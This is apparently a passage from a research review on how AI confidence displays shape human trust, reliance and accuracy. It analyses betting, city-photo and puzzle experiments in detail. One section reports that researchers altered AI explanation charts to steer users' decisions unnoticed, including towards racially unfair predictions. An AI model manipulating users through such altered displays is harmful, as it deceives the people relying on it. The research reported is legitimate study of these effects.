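An inflated display also risks changing how sure users are of themselves. According to *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), people's confidence in their own judgment moves towards the confidence the AI displays, though feedback weakens the effect. When the AI acted as an adviser, participants with less well-calibrated self-confidence also tended to make less accurate final decisions.

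Modeling the user and then altering the display also works on explanations. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) altered charts that show how much each piece of information contributed to an AI's prediction, aiming to steer people towards the answer most likely to be right. Accuracy improved on three of four tasks. On the fourth, people were already right more than 80% of the time. Participants had seen correct answers only during five practice questions.

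The same technique also worked when Li and Yin used it to make people's decisions less fair, for example by nudging them to predict that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. In both cases, participants rated the altered explanations as no less transparent or useful than ordinary ones. A developer could therefore change people's decisions for better or worse without their noticing, at least when people can't compare the display with actual outcomes.

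### Adjusted displays with feedback

Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their inflated display can mislead users, and they do not propose it for practical use. They also treated each user's behaviour as fixed, although people may adapt to an AI over time. Their participants had little opportunity to adapt because they received no feedback on individual questions.

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, did show people the outcomes. They adjusted the displayed probabilities using prospect theory, an account of risky choice in which people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. In their version, people treat a stated 90% as about 79% and a stated 10% as about 17%. The adjusted display reverses this by pushing probabilities towards 0% and 100%, so an event with a 79% chance appears as roughly 90%.

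In one experiment, 150 people saw forecasts of rain and said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people decided whether to approve loans, with small bonuses for good decisions. Everyone saw 20 cases and learned the outcome of each. People's decisions followed the forecasts more closely with the adjusted display than with a calibrated one. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two displays, and they did not change significantly from the first case to the last.

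This is encouraging for adjusted displays, but it does not show that decisions improved. The researchers measured how closely decisions followed the forecasts, and people might follow extreme forecasts more consistently only because these leave less room for hesitation. When the researchers paired similar forecasts with random outcomes, people followed them less and trusted them least, so they could apparently tell that a display was worthless. A moderate exaggeration is much harder to detect in 20 cases. Even if every forecast had read 90% and the true rate was 79%, participants would have seen about 16 hits instead of 18.

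A display can also take account of the user without exaggerating the AI's confidence. In a card game in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025), players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile would be red or black. They then saw the AI's estimate, could revise their guess, and learned the result. Because players had information that the AI lacked, an estimate could be calibrated overall and still be too high or too low for players who had seen particular cards. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) gives this as a reason why ordinary calibration may not improve joint decisions.

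The researchers used data from 302 earlier players to correct the AI's estimates. They grouped past rounds by the AI's estimate and by how sure the player was, then showed each new player the actual share of red cards in the matching group. Two players could therefore see different but accurate figures for the same pile. The share of players who made the better guess rose by only about 2 percentage points, and the evidence was strong only for rounds in which the first guess was already the better one. Inflation gained 8.5 points on the art task in the UK, but the tasks are too different for a fair comparison. Outcomes would give users no reason to discount the corrected display, an advantage that matters more when users get feedback. Outcomes do give users a reason to discount an inflated display, and people learned to do so over the 50 trials of the dot experiment by Li and Steyvers.

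## 2023: confidently wrong answers compared with hesitantly right ones

In 2022, Vodrahalli and colleagues did not tell participants which answers were right, so participants could not see when the AI was confidently wrong. A year later, Dhuliawala and colleagues revealed the outcome of every answer. They also showed participants a short run of misleading confidence figures to test how much trust people would lose and whether they would regain it. A few confidently wrong answers made people more cautious for the rest of the session. Hesitantly right answers damaged trust less, though they cost participants almost as much money. Dhuliawala and colleagues see no conflict with the 2022 result, because the earlier experiment did not examine how people react to errors over time.

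### The betting game

Each participant saw 60 questions, one at a time, with the AI's answer and its confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet 0 to 10 cents on that judgment, and then learned the outcome. In the paper's example, the question is which painting was discovered in a hidden vault in 2020. The AI answers "The Forgotten Masterpiece" by Michael Chen, with 91% confidence. A participant who judges this answer right and bets 8 cents wins 8 cents if the AI is right and loses 8 cents if it is wrong.

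The painting does not exist. The researchers had ChatGPT write questions that look answerable but lack a key piece of information, along with two plausible answers to each. They then removed any question an expert might be able to answer. They had first tried real trivia questions, but some participants looked up the answers to win more money. With invented questions, the confidence display was the only useful clue.

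The AI was not real either. A program decided whether each answer was right and then drew a confidence figure, with every value in the range equally likely:

| Type of answer | Chance of being right | Confidence if right | Confidence if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 45–85% | 20–55% |
| Confidently wrong | 0% | – | 70–100% |
| Hesitantly right | 100% | 10–40% | – |

The ordinary answers are always wrong when the displayed confidence is below 45% and always right when it is above 55%. About a quarter fall in between, and two thirds of those are right. The best strategy is therefore to call everything above 45% right and everything below it wrong. This gives the correct verdict 91% of the time, and someone who also bet 10 cents on every question would earn about 8.3 cents per question.

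A control group of 39 people saw 60 ordinary answers. A second group of 30 people saw ten ordinary answers, then five confidently wrong ones, then 45 more ordinary ones. A third group of 40 people saw the same sequence, but with five hesitantly right answers in place of the confidently wrong ones. The last 45 answers followed the same rules in all three groups, so any difference between the groups on those answers should come from answers 11 to 15 or from chance.

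The design depends on the feedback after each bet. In the four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people adjusted to an adviser's quality only when they learned the right answers.

### The effect of five bad answers

Dhuliawala and colleagues report that only 20% of people recognized that the first confidently wrong answer was wrong, and that the average bet on it was 8 cents.

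People who saw the five confidently wrong answers bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the control group. They were also worse at telling when the AI was right. They judged correctly 78% of the time, compared with 89% for the control group and 91% for the best possible strategy.

The 78% figure probably exaggerates the lasting harm to people's judgment. In another table in the paper, which starts at question 19, the same group's accuracy is 86% to 90%, compared with 92% for the control group. The 78% may include the five planted answers, which nearly everyone would have got wrong at first.

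People differ a lot in how much they like to bet, so a few bold participants could shift the average of a small group. The researchers therefore also compared each person's bets before and after the bad answers, using a method called interrupted time series analysis. In simplified form, the model is

$$B_t=\beta_0+\beta_1 t+\beta_2\,[t>15]+\dots$$

Here $B_t$ is the bet on question *t*, $\beta_0$ is the starting level and $\beta_1$ is a steady trend as the person gains experience. The bracket equals 1 after question 15 and 0 before it, so $\beta_2$ is the sudden change in betting once the bad answers are over. The remaining terms account for the tendency of neighbouring bets to be similar. The estimated change was a drop of 1.4 cents. This may be slightly too small, because the "before" period includes the five bad answers, when many people had probably already started to bet less.

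The five hesitantly right answers lowered bets much less, though the difference from the control group was still statistically significant. The paper shows the size of this effect only in a graph.

Lower trust also cost people money. The researchers measured how fast each group's winnings grew after question 15. The losses below follow from those rates:

| Group | Earnings per question | Loss over 45 questions | Share of earnings lost |
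|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 5.2 cents | – | – |
| Hesitantly right | 4.2 cents | 45 cents | 19% |
| Confidently wrong | 4.0 cents | 54 cents | 23% |

The 54 cents that the five confidently wrong answers cost people afterwards is more than anyone could have lost on the answers themselves, since the most they could bet on those was 50 cents in total.

Confidently wrong and hesitantly right answers differed much less in their effect on earnings than in their effect on bets. If people who saw hesitantly right answers went on betting nearly as much as the control group but earned 19% less, they must have misjudged more answers or bet more heavily on the wrong ones. After seeing five right answers at 10% to 40% confidence, they may have begun to accept such answers, even though every ordinary answer below 45% was wrong. Measuring trust by bets alone would miss this kind of harm.

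### From one error to nine

The researchers also varied the number of confidently wrong answers. Each group in the table below had 27 to 39 people. The "drop" column gives the sudden change in betting estimated by the time series model.

| Wrong answers planted | Earnings per question | Drop | Bet, questions 19–40 | Correct, questions 19–40 | Bet, questions 41–60 | Correct, questions 41–60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
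| 0 | 5.3 cents | – | 6.6 cents | 92% | 6.8 cents | 92% |
| 1 | 4.8 cents | 0.5 | 6.2 cents | 87% | 6.4 cents | 88% |
| 3 | 5.0 cents | 0.8 | 5.9 cents | 84% | 5.9 cents | 82% |
| 5 | 4.0 cents | 1.4 | 5.4 cents | 86% | 5.3 cents | 90% |
| 7 | 3.7 cents | 1.2 | 5.5 cents | 80% | 5.5 cents | 86% |
| 9 | 2.9 cents | 0.9 | 5.6 cents | 72% | 5.8 cents | 84% |

A single confidently wrong answer had no clear effect on bets, since the 0.5-cent drop could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). People should react this way, because one error is weak evidence about whether the displayed confidence is reliable. Three errors clearly lowered bets, and five lowered them more. Errors beyond the fifth did not lower bets further, and people who saw nine bet slightly more than people who saw five.

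People's judgment recovered more than their bets did. Shortly after nine errors, people judged 72% of answers correctly, 20 percentage points below the control group. By the last 20 questions, the gap had shrunk to 8 points. It shrank from 12 points to 6 for people who saw seven errors, and from 6 to 2 for those who saw five. Bets hardly moved in any group. At the end, people who had seen five errors were still betting 1.5 cents less than the control group, even though their judgment was almost as good.

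This means they could again tell good answers from bad ones but were no longer willing to bet on it. Because a win and a loss are worth the same amount in this game, anyone who thinks they are more likely to be right than wrong will earn the most, on average, by betting the full 10 cents.

By a rough calculation, caution accounts for about three quarters of the earnings lost by the group that saw five errors, and poorer judgment for the rest. If people bet the same amount whether they turn out to be right or wrong, their earnings per question are the average bet multiplied by the difference between the shares of correct and incorrect judgments. This gives 6.7 × 0.84, or about 5.6 cents, for the control group and 5.35 × 0.76, or about 4.1 cents, for the group that saw five errors, both close to the actual earnings. With the smaller bets but the control group's judgment, earnings would be 4.5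 cents.

By the same calculation, the nine-error group improved somewhat despite its low earnings. It would have earned about 2.5 cents per question up to question 40 and 3.9 cents afterwards, with almost all of the gain coming from better judgment.

The table shows less clearly how harm grows with each extra error. People who saw one error had at least seven ordinary answers in which to recover before question 19, while people who saw nine had none, so some of the difference in the earlier columns may reflect the time since the last error. The results are also uneven, since people who saw three errors earned more than those who saw one or five, although by the end their judgment was worse than either group's.

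Dhuliawala and colleagues describe the recovery as very slow, but the table shows no recovery in bets relative to the control group. The session ended after 60 questions, so nobody knows whether the gap would have closed with more. The table also covers only two time windows, so it doesn't show when judgment began to improve.

### From mathematics to trivia and back

An AI system's confidence may be accurate on some subjects but not on others. The researchers tested whether errors in one subject damage trust in another. They showed 62 people trivia and mathematics questions, with a label on each. The confidently wrong answers were all about mathematics for half of these people and all about trivia for the other half.

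Distrust partly spread from the affected subject to the other one. After the errors, bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected subject and by 0.53 cents on the other, slightly more than half as much. On average, people bet 5.0 cents on the affected subject and 5.4 cents on the other. The paper combines the two groups, so these figures do not show whether distrust spread more easily after errors in mathematics than after errors in trivia.

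No group saw the mixture without planted errors, so part of the drop on the unaffected subject could have another cause, such as boredom. Any such cause seems unlikely to explain much of the drop, because bets in the main control group rose over the session.

In *trust intervention*, the dataset that Dhuliawala and colleagues released with their paper, one participant had won 50 cents after ten questions. They then accepted two wrong mathematics answers, given with 72% and 94% confidence, and lost 18 cents. On the next three mathematics answers, at 82%, 86% and 93%, they bet that the AI was wrong and won each time. Two questions later they accepted a mathematics answer at 71%, but bet only 4 cents on it. They rejected a trivia answer at 59%, although it was right, and accepted the next one, at 68%, with a bet of 8 cents.

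This is only one person, but it shows how quickly someone can adapt when feedback is immediate. After two errors, the participant treated the AI's high confidence in mathematics as a sign that the answer was wrong, and soon had to unlearn this.

Doubting an AI's trivia answers after errors in mathematics makes sense if the same system handles both subjects. In this experiment the same rules produced both sets of confidence figures, and participants had no reason to think otherwise, so partial doubt was sensible. The paper notes that some real systems pass different tasks to specialised models behind a single interface, so users might lose trust in a model that did not make the errors. The experiment may also have made it easier than usual to treat the subjects separately, because everyday questions are not labelled by subject.

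### Bad confidence and bad answers

The main conclusion, that confidently wrong answers damage trust more than hesitantly right ones, has an important weakness because the two kinds of answer differ in correctness as well as confidence. By question 15, a typical participant had seen the AI get about 7 answers right in the confidently wrong group, 10 or 11 in the control group, and about 12 in the hesitantly right group.

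People who have just watched an AI get more than half of its answers wrong have good reason to trust it less, even if they ignore its confidence. Dhuliawala and colleagues did not compare five wrong answers at high confidence with five wrong answers at low confidence, which would have isolated the effect of confidence by keeping the AI's accuracy the same in both groups.

Other work suggests that accuracy explains much of the difference. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), another version of the paper by Li, Yang and colleagues, held accuracy constant. Trust in the AI's predictions ended at 4.42 out of 7 whether the display was overconfident or underconfident.

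The display that lost more trust had also become less useful, because the confidently wrong answers damaged its discrimination more than the hesitantly right ones did. Only 30% of ordinary answers are wrong, so five extra wrong answers make up a large part of all the wrong answers a person sees. Under the rules above, the ordinary answers have an AUROC of about 0.96. Adding five confidently wrong answers lowers the AUROC for the whole session to about 0.76, while adding five hesitantly right ones lowers it only to about 0.88.

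The two conditions differ less clearly in how much money participants could lose by following the displayed confidence. Participants lost money if they accepted a confidently wrong answer, but also if they rejected a hesitantly right one and bet accordingly. Someone who used the best strategy for ordinary answers would have misjudged all five planted answers in either group. The game therefore leaves out an important feature of ordinary use, where wrongly accepting an answer can do real harm but wrongly doubting one may waste only a little time.

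The hesitantly right condition is the better evidence that misleading confidence can damage trust by itself. The planted answers made the AI more accurate in that group, which should have increased trust, but people still bet less than the control group. The misleading confidence figures are the obvious explanation, although losing five bets may also have made people cautious.

It is less certain how much worse confidently wrong answers are than hesitantly right ones. The paper compares each group with the control group but reports no direct test between the two groups. Their earnings differed by 0.2 cents per question, which is a small difference for groups of 30 and 40 people.

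Dhuliawala and colleagues also trained a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of past events, to predict people's bets. The summary changed more sharply during confidently wrong answers than during hesitantly right ones. This is consistent with the asymmetry but doesn't independently confirm it, because the network learned from the same people's bets.

The researchers also cite Thoma's finding that people judge underconfidence in others more kindly than overconfidence. People might extend the same sympathy to an AI, but the difference in accuracy alone could also explain the result.

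### A "calibrated" display that was too modest

The control display, which the paper calls calibrated, was underconfident by about 13 percentage points on average. The rules imply an expected calibration error about twice as large, 0.27, because its high confidence figures were too low and its low ones too high. The display in Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiment had an error of 0.074 before its confidence figures were inflated.

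The paper's appendix gives the control group's error as "0.29%", which, given the rules, must mean 0.29, or 29 points. The other groups had nearly the same error, between 0.28 and 0.30, because five or even nine planted answers barely change an average over 60. By this standard measure, the display that lost people's trust was no worse than the one that kept it. The researchers conclude that developers should also measure how people interpret confidence and react to it.

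The low confidence of the ordinary answers shaped people's expectations. Control participants' accuracy suggests that people quickly learned to trust any answer with displayed confidence above 55%, and so had already learned to correct for an underconfident display when the confidently wrong answers appeared.

A truly calibrated display would have prepared people better. A quarter of its answers at 75% confidence would be wrong, so users would see some fairly confident mistakes from the beginning. Five more might surprise them less, especially if they were spread out. The drop of 1.4 cents may therefore be larger than the same number of errors would cause in ordinary use.

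The lasting caution was also not clearly irrational. Over the whole session, a typical participant in the confidently wrong group saw about 14 right answers and five wrong ones at 70% confidence or higher, a success rate of about 74%. A typical member of the control group saw about 16 answers at that level of confidence, all of them right. Participants in the confidently wrong group who gave equal weight to everything they had seen would therefore have had good reason to bet less on high-confidence answers than the control group did, right up to the last question.

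This defence applies only to high-confidence answers. Answers between 55% and 70% were always right in both groups, so people who became equally cautious about those lost money by doing so. A very observant participant could also have noticed that ordinary answers never went above 85%. About half of the planted answers did, and every answer above that level was wrong.

But participants did not know the rules, or whether the errors would return. If an AI suddenly makes five confident mistakes, the user may reasonably suspect that something about it has changed. Even after another 45 good answers, the user cannot be sure that the mistakes have stopped.

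### What a bet measures

Bets have one advantage over trust ratings, which is that people have money at stake. But the size of a bet also depends on the person's habits. One control participant in *trust intervention* bet the full 10 cents on all but one question from the fourth onwards, including losing bets that answers marked 33% and 32% were right. The participant finished with $2.66, and we can infer almost nothing from the size of these bets about how much they trusted the AI.

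The researchers' attempts to predict people's behaviour show how much history and habit matter. They tested several statistical models on participants whose data the models had not used:

| What the model used | Correctly predicted whether the person accepted the answer | Average error in predicting the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same guess every time) | 69.2% | 3.2 cents |
| Current confidence only | 81.8% | 2.9 cents |
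| Confidence and a summary of the person's history | 82.8% | 2.0 cents |
| The sequence of past interactions (recurrent network) | 85.0% | 1.8 cents |

The displayed confidence alone predicted most decisions to accept or reject an answer, and adding the person's history improved the predictions little. History mattered much more for predicting the size of the bet. This fits the results for the different numbers of errors, where people's judgment partly recovered but their bets stayed low. Past errors may affect how much people are willing to risk on an AI more than whether they accept its answers.

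However, that history reflects people's betting habits as well as their experience with the AI. The most informative input for predicting a bet was the person's average earlier bet, with an importance of 63%, compared with 31% for the AI's confidence. Someone who bet 10 cents on everything before the errors will probably bet a lot afterwards. Comparing each person's bets with their own earlier ones helps to correct for these habits, but comparing simple group averages does not.

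Losing money may also have made people more careful for reasons unrelated to trust. After ten questions, three participants in the dataset had 50, 26 and 38 cents. Losing 8 cents on each of five answers would take away most or all of that. This could explain some caution soon after the errors, but it is a weaker explanation for the last 20 questions, because by then most people would have won back much more than they had lost.

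The small groups make the finer differences hard to interpret. If people's average bets typically vary by about 2 cents from person to person, two groups of 30 would often differ by half a cent by chance. The gap of 1.2 to 1.5 cents between the control group and the people who saw five errors is large enough to take seriously, but the gap of 0.2 to 0.5 cents between people who saw five errors and people who saw nine is too small.

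### Seven minutes

The session took 6.7 minutes on average. At that pace, the paper's "long-term" effect on trust covers about five minutes, the time people spent on the 45 answers after the errors. People sped up during the session, taking about 4.6 seconds to judge an answer at the beginning and 2.2 seconds at the end.

Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that people often use real systems in short bursts, and that the time between them might soften strong feelings of trust or distrust. Distrust may also persist, because someone who stops using an AI after a bad experience will never see it improve. The study's participants could not stop using the AI in this way, because they had to judge every answer before moving on.

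The stakes were also unusual, because a correct judgment won exactly as much as an incorrect one lost, and people learned the result immediately. Caution greatly reduced people's winnings in this game, but it could be worth having in a hospital. A doctor who wrongly doubts an AI's report of a clear scan loses only the time needed to check the scan by hand, whereas wrongly accepting the report may mean missing a tumour.

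## 2024 to 2026: most users miss the miscalibration, and disclosure lowers trust in the answers

Participants in the 2023 betting experiment could easily notice misleading confidence because the bad answers came one after another and they learned the outcome of each. A display that is ten points too high on every answer is much harder to notice, especially if users never learn the right answers. Li and colleagues tested displays of this kind in two experiments. Most participants did not notice the bias unless the researchers pointed it out, and the bias made their decisions worse. Participants who were told about it trusted the AI's answers less, although the answers were as good as before, and their decisions did not improve.

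### Ten points too high or too low

Each experiment had 126 participants, 42 for each of three confidence displays. They decided whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw the AI's answer with its confidence as a percentage and a pointer on a coloured bar, and could then change their own answer. The AI was a script that was right 70% of the time in all three groups. Only its displayed confidence differed, averaging 60%, 70% or 80%. Each confidence score stayed within 15 points of the average, so the overconfident display ranged from 65% to 95% and the underconfident one from 45% to 75%.

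The paper calls the middle display well calibrated because its average matches the AI's accuracy. This definition is weaker than the usual one, since answers marked 85% need not have been right more often than answers marked 55%. It is enough for studying the effects of displays that are too high or too low overall.

Participants did ten practice tasks, filled in a survey about trust, and then did 30 more tasks without feedback. Participants in the first experiment got no feedback during practice either.

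In the survey, participants read what "unconfident", "well-calibrated" and "overconfident" meant and chose the term they thought fitted the AI. Only 12 of the 42 people with the underconfident AI (29%) and 11 of the 42 with the overconfident one (26%) chose correctly. Most people in both groups chose "well-calibrated". These figures may overstate how many noticed the miscalibration, because a third of people would be right by guessing at random.

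| First experiment | Underconfident | Calibrated | Overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the predictions (1–7) | 4.99 | 5.17 | 5.22 |
| Trust in the confidence scores (1–7) | 4.91 | 5.11 | 4.92 |
| Adoption rate | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| Over-reliance | 30% | 28% | 41% |
| Under-reliance | 83% | 73% | 73% |
| Gain in accuracy | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |

None of the differences in trust was statistically significant, but people adopted the overconfident AI's answers far more often than the underconfident AI's. They assumed the displayed confidence was accurate and relied on it.

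The under-reliance rates are high, even with the calibrated display, mostly because the researchers counted every right AI answer that a participant did not switch to, which appears to include answers the participant already had. People working alone were right about 65% of the time, so the rate could hardly fall below 65%. On the remaining third of the AI's right answers, participants accepted the correction roughly 77% of the time with the calibrated display and 48% with the underconfident one.

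The harm from overconfidence looks smaller when counted in answers than in percentages. The AI gave nine wrong answers in the 30 main tasks, so a rise in over-reliance from 28% to 41% means about one extra switch to a wrong answer per person. The gain in accuracy fell by 4.7 points, or 1.4 questions out of 30.

If participants started near 65%, those with the calibrated display finished near 77%, well above the AI's own 70%, and those with a biased display finished near 72%. The AI still helped people who saw a biased display, but either bias reduced the improvement by around two fifths.

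Inflated confidence helped in the 2022 experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues, probably because the AI in that experiment was more accurate. In the city task, if people and the AI make errors independently, the AI is right in only about 50% of disagreements and the person in about 40%, so getting people to switch to the AI's answer more often would improve their accuracy only slightly.

Li and colleagues also used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the lost accuracy came from over-reliance. Over-reliance lowered the overconfident group's accuracy by about 6.2 points, more frequent adoption raised it by about 2.9, and the small remainder could be due to chance. They conclude that over-reliance fully explains the harm. That result was almost inevitable, because over-reliance here means giving up a right answer for a wrong one, which lowers accuracy by definition.

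### Why ten practice answers reveal little

Even a perfect statistician could not have identified the bias from ten answers, though Li and colleagues interpret the failure to notice it as too much trust in the confidence scores.

Suppose a user sees every outcome and wants to know whether an AI that displays an average confidence of $p_0$ is really right only a share $p_1$ of the time. The user is willing to accuse an honest display 5% of the time and wants to catch a biased one 80% of the time. The number of outcomes needed is approximately

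$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to those two error rates. For an AI that is right 70% of the time, this gives:

| Average displayed confidence | Bias | Outcomes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 points too high | about 20 |
| 80% | 10 points too high | about 110 |
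| 75% | 5 points too high | about 480 |
| 60% | 10 points too low | about 140 |
| 50% | 20 points too low | about 40 |

A bias half as large takes at least four times as long to detect. Underconfidence also takes longer to detect than overconfidence of the same size, because outcomes vary more when the claimed success rate is closer to 50%.

Users may accept more errors than a statistician would. But to tell 70% accuracy from 80% and be right three times in four, whether or not the display is biased, they would still need about 34 outcomes.

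The AI got seven of its ten answers right in the practice round. An AI with a true accuracy of 80% would get seven or fewer right in 32% of such rounds, and one with a true accuracy of 60% would get seven or more right in 38%. A user who initially thought accuracies of 70% and 80% were equally likely should end the round only 57% sure that the true figure was 70%.

Participants in the first experiment could not see whether the AI was right and could only compare its answers with their own. A person who is right 65% of the time would agree with a 70%-accurate AI on about 51% of the photographs and with an 80%-accurate one on about 56%. These figures assume that errors are independent and that wrong guesses are spread evenly over the other two cities. Telling the two AIs apart by their agreement rates would require nearly 700 photographs. People can do better by giving more weight to disagreements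 on photographs they are sure about, but probably not well enough to tell the AIs apart with only ten photographs.

The same arithmetic helps explain why trust ratings did not differ in the rain and loan experiments by Nizri and colleagues, where participants did see outcomes. The uncalibrated models had expected calibration errors of 0.089 for rain and 0.064 for loans, compared with less than 0.01 after calibration. Participants had to recall both the forecast and the outcome before they rated their trust, so they almost certainly noticed the results. But they saw only 20 cases, and even if all of the error in the rain forecasts had been exaggeration, they would have needed about 90 to detect it reliably.

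Participants in the first city experiment therefore had little reason to call the AI miscalibrated. They assumed that an unfamiliar display was accurate until proved otherwise, which may have been a mistake. The 2026 dot experiment gave people a better chance to notice the miscalibration, with a larger bias and 50 outcomes.

### Confidence that contradicts the answer

Users who can't identify an overall bias might still sense that something is wrong with a particular answer, and the logic-puzzle experiment by Fregosi and colleagues gives some evidence on whether they do. Its 184 participants chose among five answers to each of 20 puzzles and could revise their choice after seeing the AI's answer and confidence level. As the paper describes the procedure, participants never learned which answers were right.

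People working alone in a pilot solved about 26% of the puzzles, while the scripted AI solved 10 of the 20. On the eight puzzles where the AI's confidence matched its correctness, its advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points (95% CI 18 to 23). On the seven where confidence and correctness conflicted, the gain was 2 points (0 to 4).

This contrast is much more extreme than the one in the city task. In the eight matching puzzles, high-confidence answers were always right and low-confidence answers were always wrong, so the AUROC was 1. In the seven conflicting puzzles this was reversed, so the AUROC was 0. Anyone who took the confidence into account at all would do better on the matching puzzles. The result shows that people use confidence labels, but not how much harm a display would do if its confidence were only somewhat too high and still separated right answers from wrong ones.

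Participants often rejected right answers when the AI showed low confidence. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, the odds of rejecting its advice were 6.3 times the odds of accepting it if confidence was low, but only 0.54 times if it was high. Confident wrong answers were less persuasive than confident right ones. When the participant's first answer was right and the AI confidently disagreed, the odds of giving in were 0.46 times the odds of standing firm. People who have solved a puzzle may know why their answer is right, which would make them harder to persuade. Because most first answers were wrong, there were also many more cases where low confidence could keep people from correcting a mistake than cases where high confidence could talk them out of a right answer.

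Participants rated the advice as slightly more useful when its confidence matched its correctness (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people sensed the mismatches without being able to say what was wrong, which is possible because seeing a proposed answer to a puzzle can make it easier to check. But participants also rated high-confidence advice much higher than low-confidence advice (2.48 against 1.87). If the matching set contained one or two more pieces of high-confidence advice than the other set, that alone could produce the gap of 0.12.

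The fixed design makes such alternatives hard to rule out. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, and each puzzle always came with the same advice and confidence level. The effect of an easier puzzle or a more convincing answer would therefore look like an effect of matching confidence. The confidence intervals are narrow because there were many participants, but the comparison is between only eight puzzles and seven.

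The puzzle order also prevents a clear test of how people react after a mistake. The researchers kept wrong or mismatched advice out of the first three puzzles so that participants would not lose trust too early. Because all participants saw the puzzles in the same order, it is hard to tell whether a later fall in reliance came from an earlier error, a harder puzzle or fatigue. The researchers recommend that future studies randomize the order and use confidence that is calibrated over many answers.

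Fregosi and colleagues think their result partly contradicts the 2022 finding that inflated confidence can help. The conflict is limited, because the AI in the 2022 study was right much more often and its inflated confidence still helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

### When researchers disclose the bias

In their second experiment, Li and colleagues told participants before the practice round whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Participants also learned the outcome of each practice task and, at the end of the round, how accurate they and the AI had been. They again received no feedback during the 30 main tasks.

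Most participants now identified the bias correctly, 76% with the underconfident AI and 74% with the overconfident one. They had read the answer a few minutes earlier, so the question measured only whether they had taken in and accepted the label.

| Second experiment | Underconfident | Calibrated | Overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the predictions (1–7) | 4.42 | 5.01 | 4.42 |
| Trust in the confidence scores (1–7) | 4.26 | 4.92 | 4.18 |
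| Adoption rate | 45% | 59% | 46% |
| Over-reliance | 32% | 29% | 32% |
| Under-reliance | 80% | 73% | 80% |
| Gain in accuracy | 7.0 points | 12.5 points | 8.0 points |

With the overconfident AI, disclosure reduced over-reliance from 41% to 32% but raised under-reliance from 73% to 80%. In the 30 main tasks, participants made about one fewer switch to a wrong answer and one or two fewer switches to right ones. Their accuracy rose by 8.0 points, which was not clearly different from the 7.2-point gain in the first experiment. With groups of 42, the study could have missed an improvement of up to about 4 points, so disclosure may have helped somewhat. With the underconfident AI, disclosure had no significant effect on any measure of reliance or accuracy.

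Without disclosure, participants adopted the overconfident AI's answers 29 percentage points more often than the underconfident AI's. With disclosure, the gap was about one point, even though the displayed figures still differed by 20 points. Participants had stopped taking the figures at face value, which is the first step in mental recalibration. If they had only corrected for the bias, both groups should have adopted answers at close to the calibrated group's rate of 59%. Both rates were about 13 points lower, as though participants had corrected the figures and then also trusted the AI less because it had needed correction.

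The wording of the labels may have contributed. The example in the overconfident label, 90% confidence with 70% accuracy, showed a bias twice as large as the real one. Someone who applied it literally would read an average confidence of 80% as 60%, slightly below what people could manage alone, and would have good reason to reject more of the AI's answers. The label also included a warning that such an AI's answers were less dependable than its confidence implied. The underconfident label had no such warning, and its example was 70% confidence with 90% accuracy. Taken literally, that example should have made people much more willing to follow the AI. Adoption rose only from 40% to 45%, which could be chance and was a much smaller change than the one after the overconfident label.

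### Equal accuracy, equal loss of trust

In the betting experiment, confidently wrong answers reduced trust more than hesitantly right ones, but they also made the AI less accurate, which could explain some of the difference. The city experiment avoids this problem because the two biased AIs and the calibrated one each got seven of the ten practice answers right. Participants saw that score before they filled in the survey.

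Trust in the predictions was 4.42 for both the overconfident and the underconfident AI, about 0.6 points lower than for the calibrated AI. Trust in the confidence scores and in the AI's overall capability was also nearly the same for the two biased AIs. When accuracy was equal and people knew about the bias, overconfidence damaged trust no more than underconfidence did.

The near-perfect match is partly luck. With 42 people in each group, the true difference could be as large as 0.4 points in either direction, about two-thirds of the 0.6-point drop that either bias caused. Compared with the first experiment, trust also fell more with the overconfident AI (0.80 points) than with the underconfident one (0.56 points), although chance could easily produce a difference of that size. A modest asymmetry remains possible, but these results are harder to reconcile with one as large as the betting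 experiment seemed to show.

The result also may not apply to users who discover a bias for themselves. These participants read a neutral definition from the researchers and had nothing at stake if the AI misled them. Someone who is harmed by acting on a wrong answer shown with 95% confidence may react more strongly than someone who reads that an AI tends to be overconfident.

The fall in trust is hardest to justify with the underconfident AI. An AI that gets seven out of ten answers right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere between 35% and 93%. Telling people that the AI was more accurate than its displayed confidence should therefore have reassured them, if it had any effect. Li and colleagues suggest that people apply social rules to machines, seeing overconfidence as arrogance and underconfidence as a lack of skill or motivation. Alternatively, an AI that can't judge its own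 answers may seem badly made in other ways too.

### What the trust questions measured

The researchers measured trust in the predictions with three statements, which participants rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The first was "I trust the AI's predictions." The other two were about whether participants felt comfortable adopting the predictions and whether they believed the AI used appropriate methods to reach them.

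The statement about methods makes the result slightly harder to interpret, because a person could reasonably think that an AI with biased confidence uses poor methods and still expect it to be right 70% of the time. This cannot easily explain the whole fall, since agreement with that one statement would have had to drop by nearly 1.8 points to lower the average by 0.6. The score of 4.42 is still above the middle of the scale, so participants trusted the AI less but did not distrust it.

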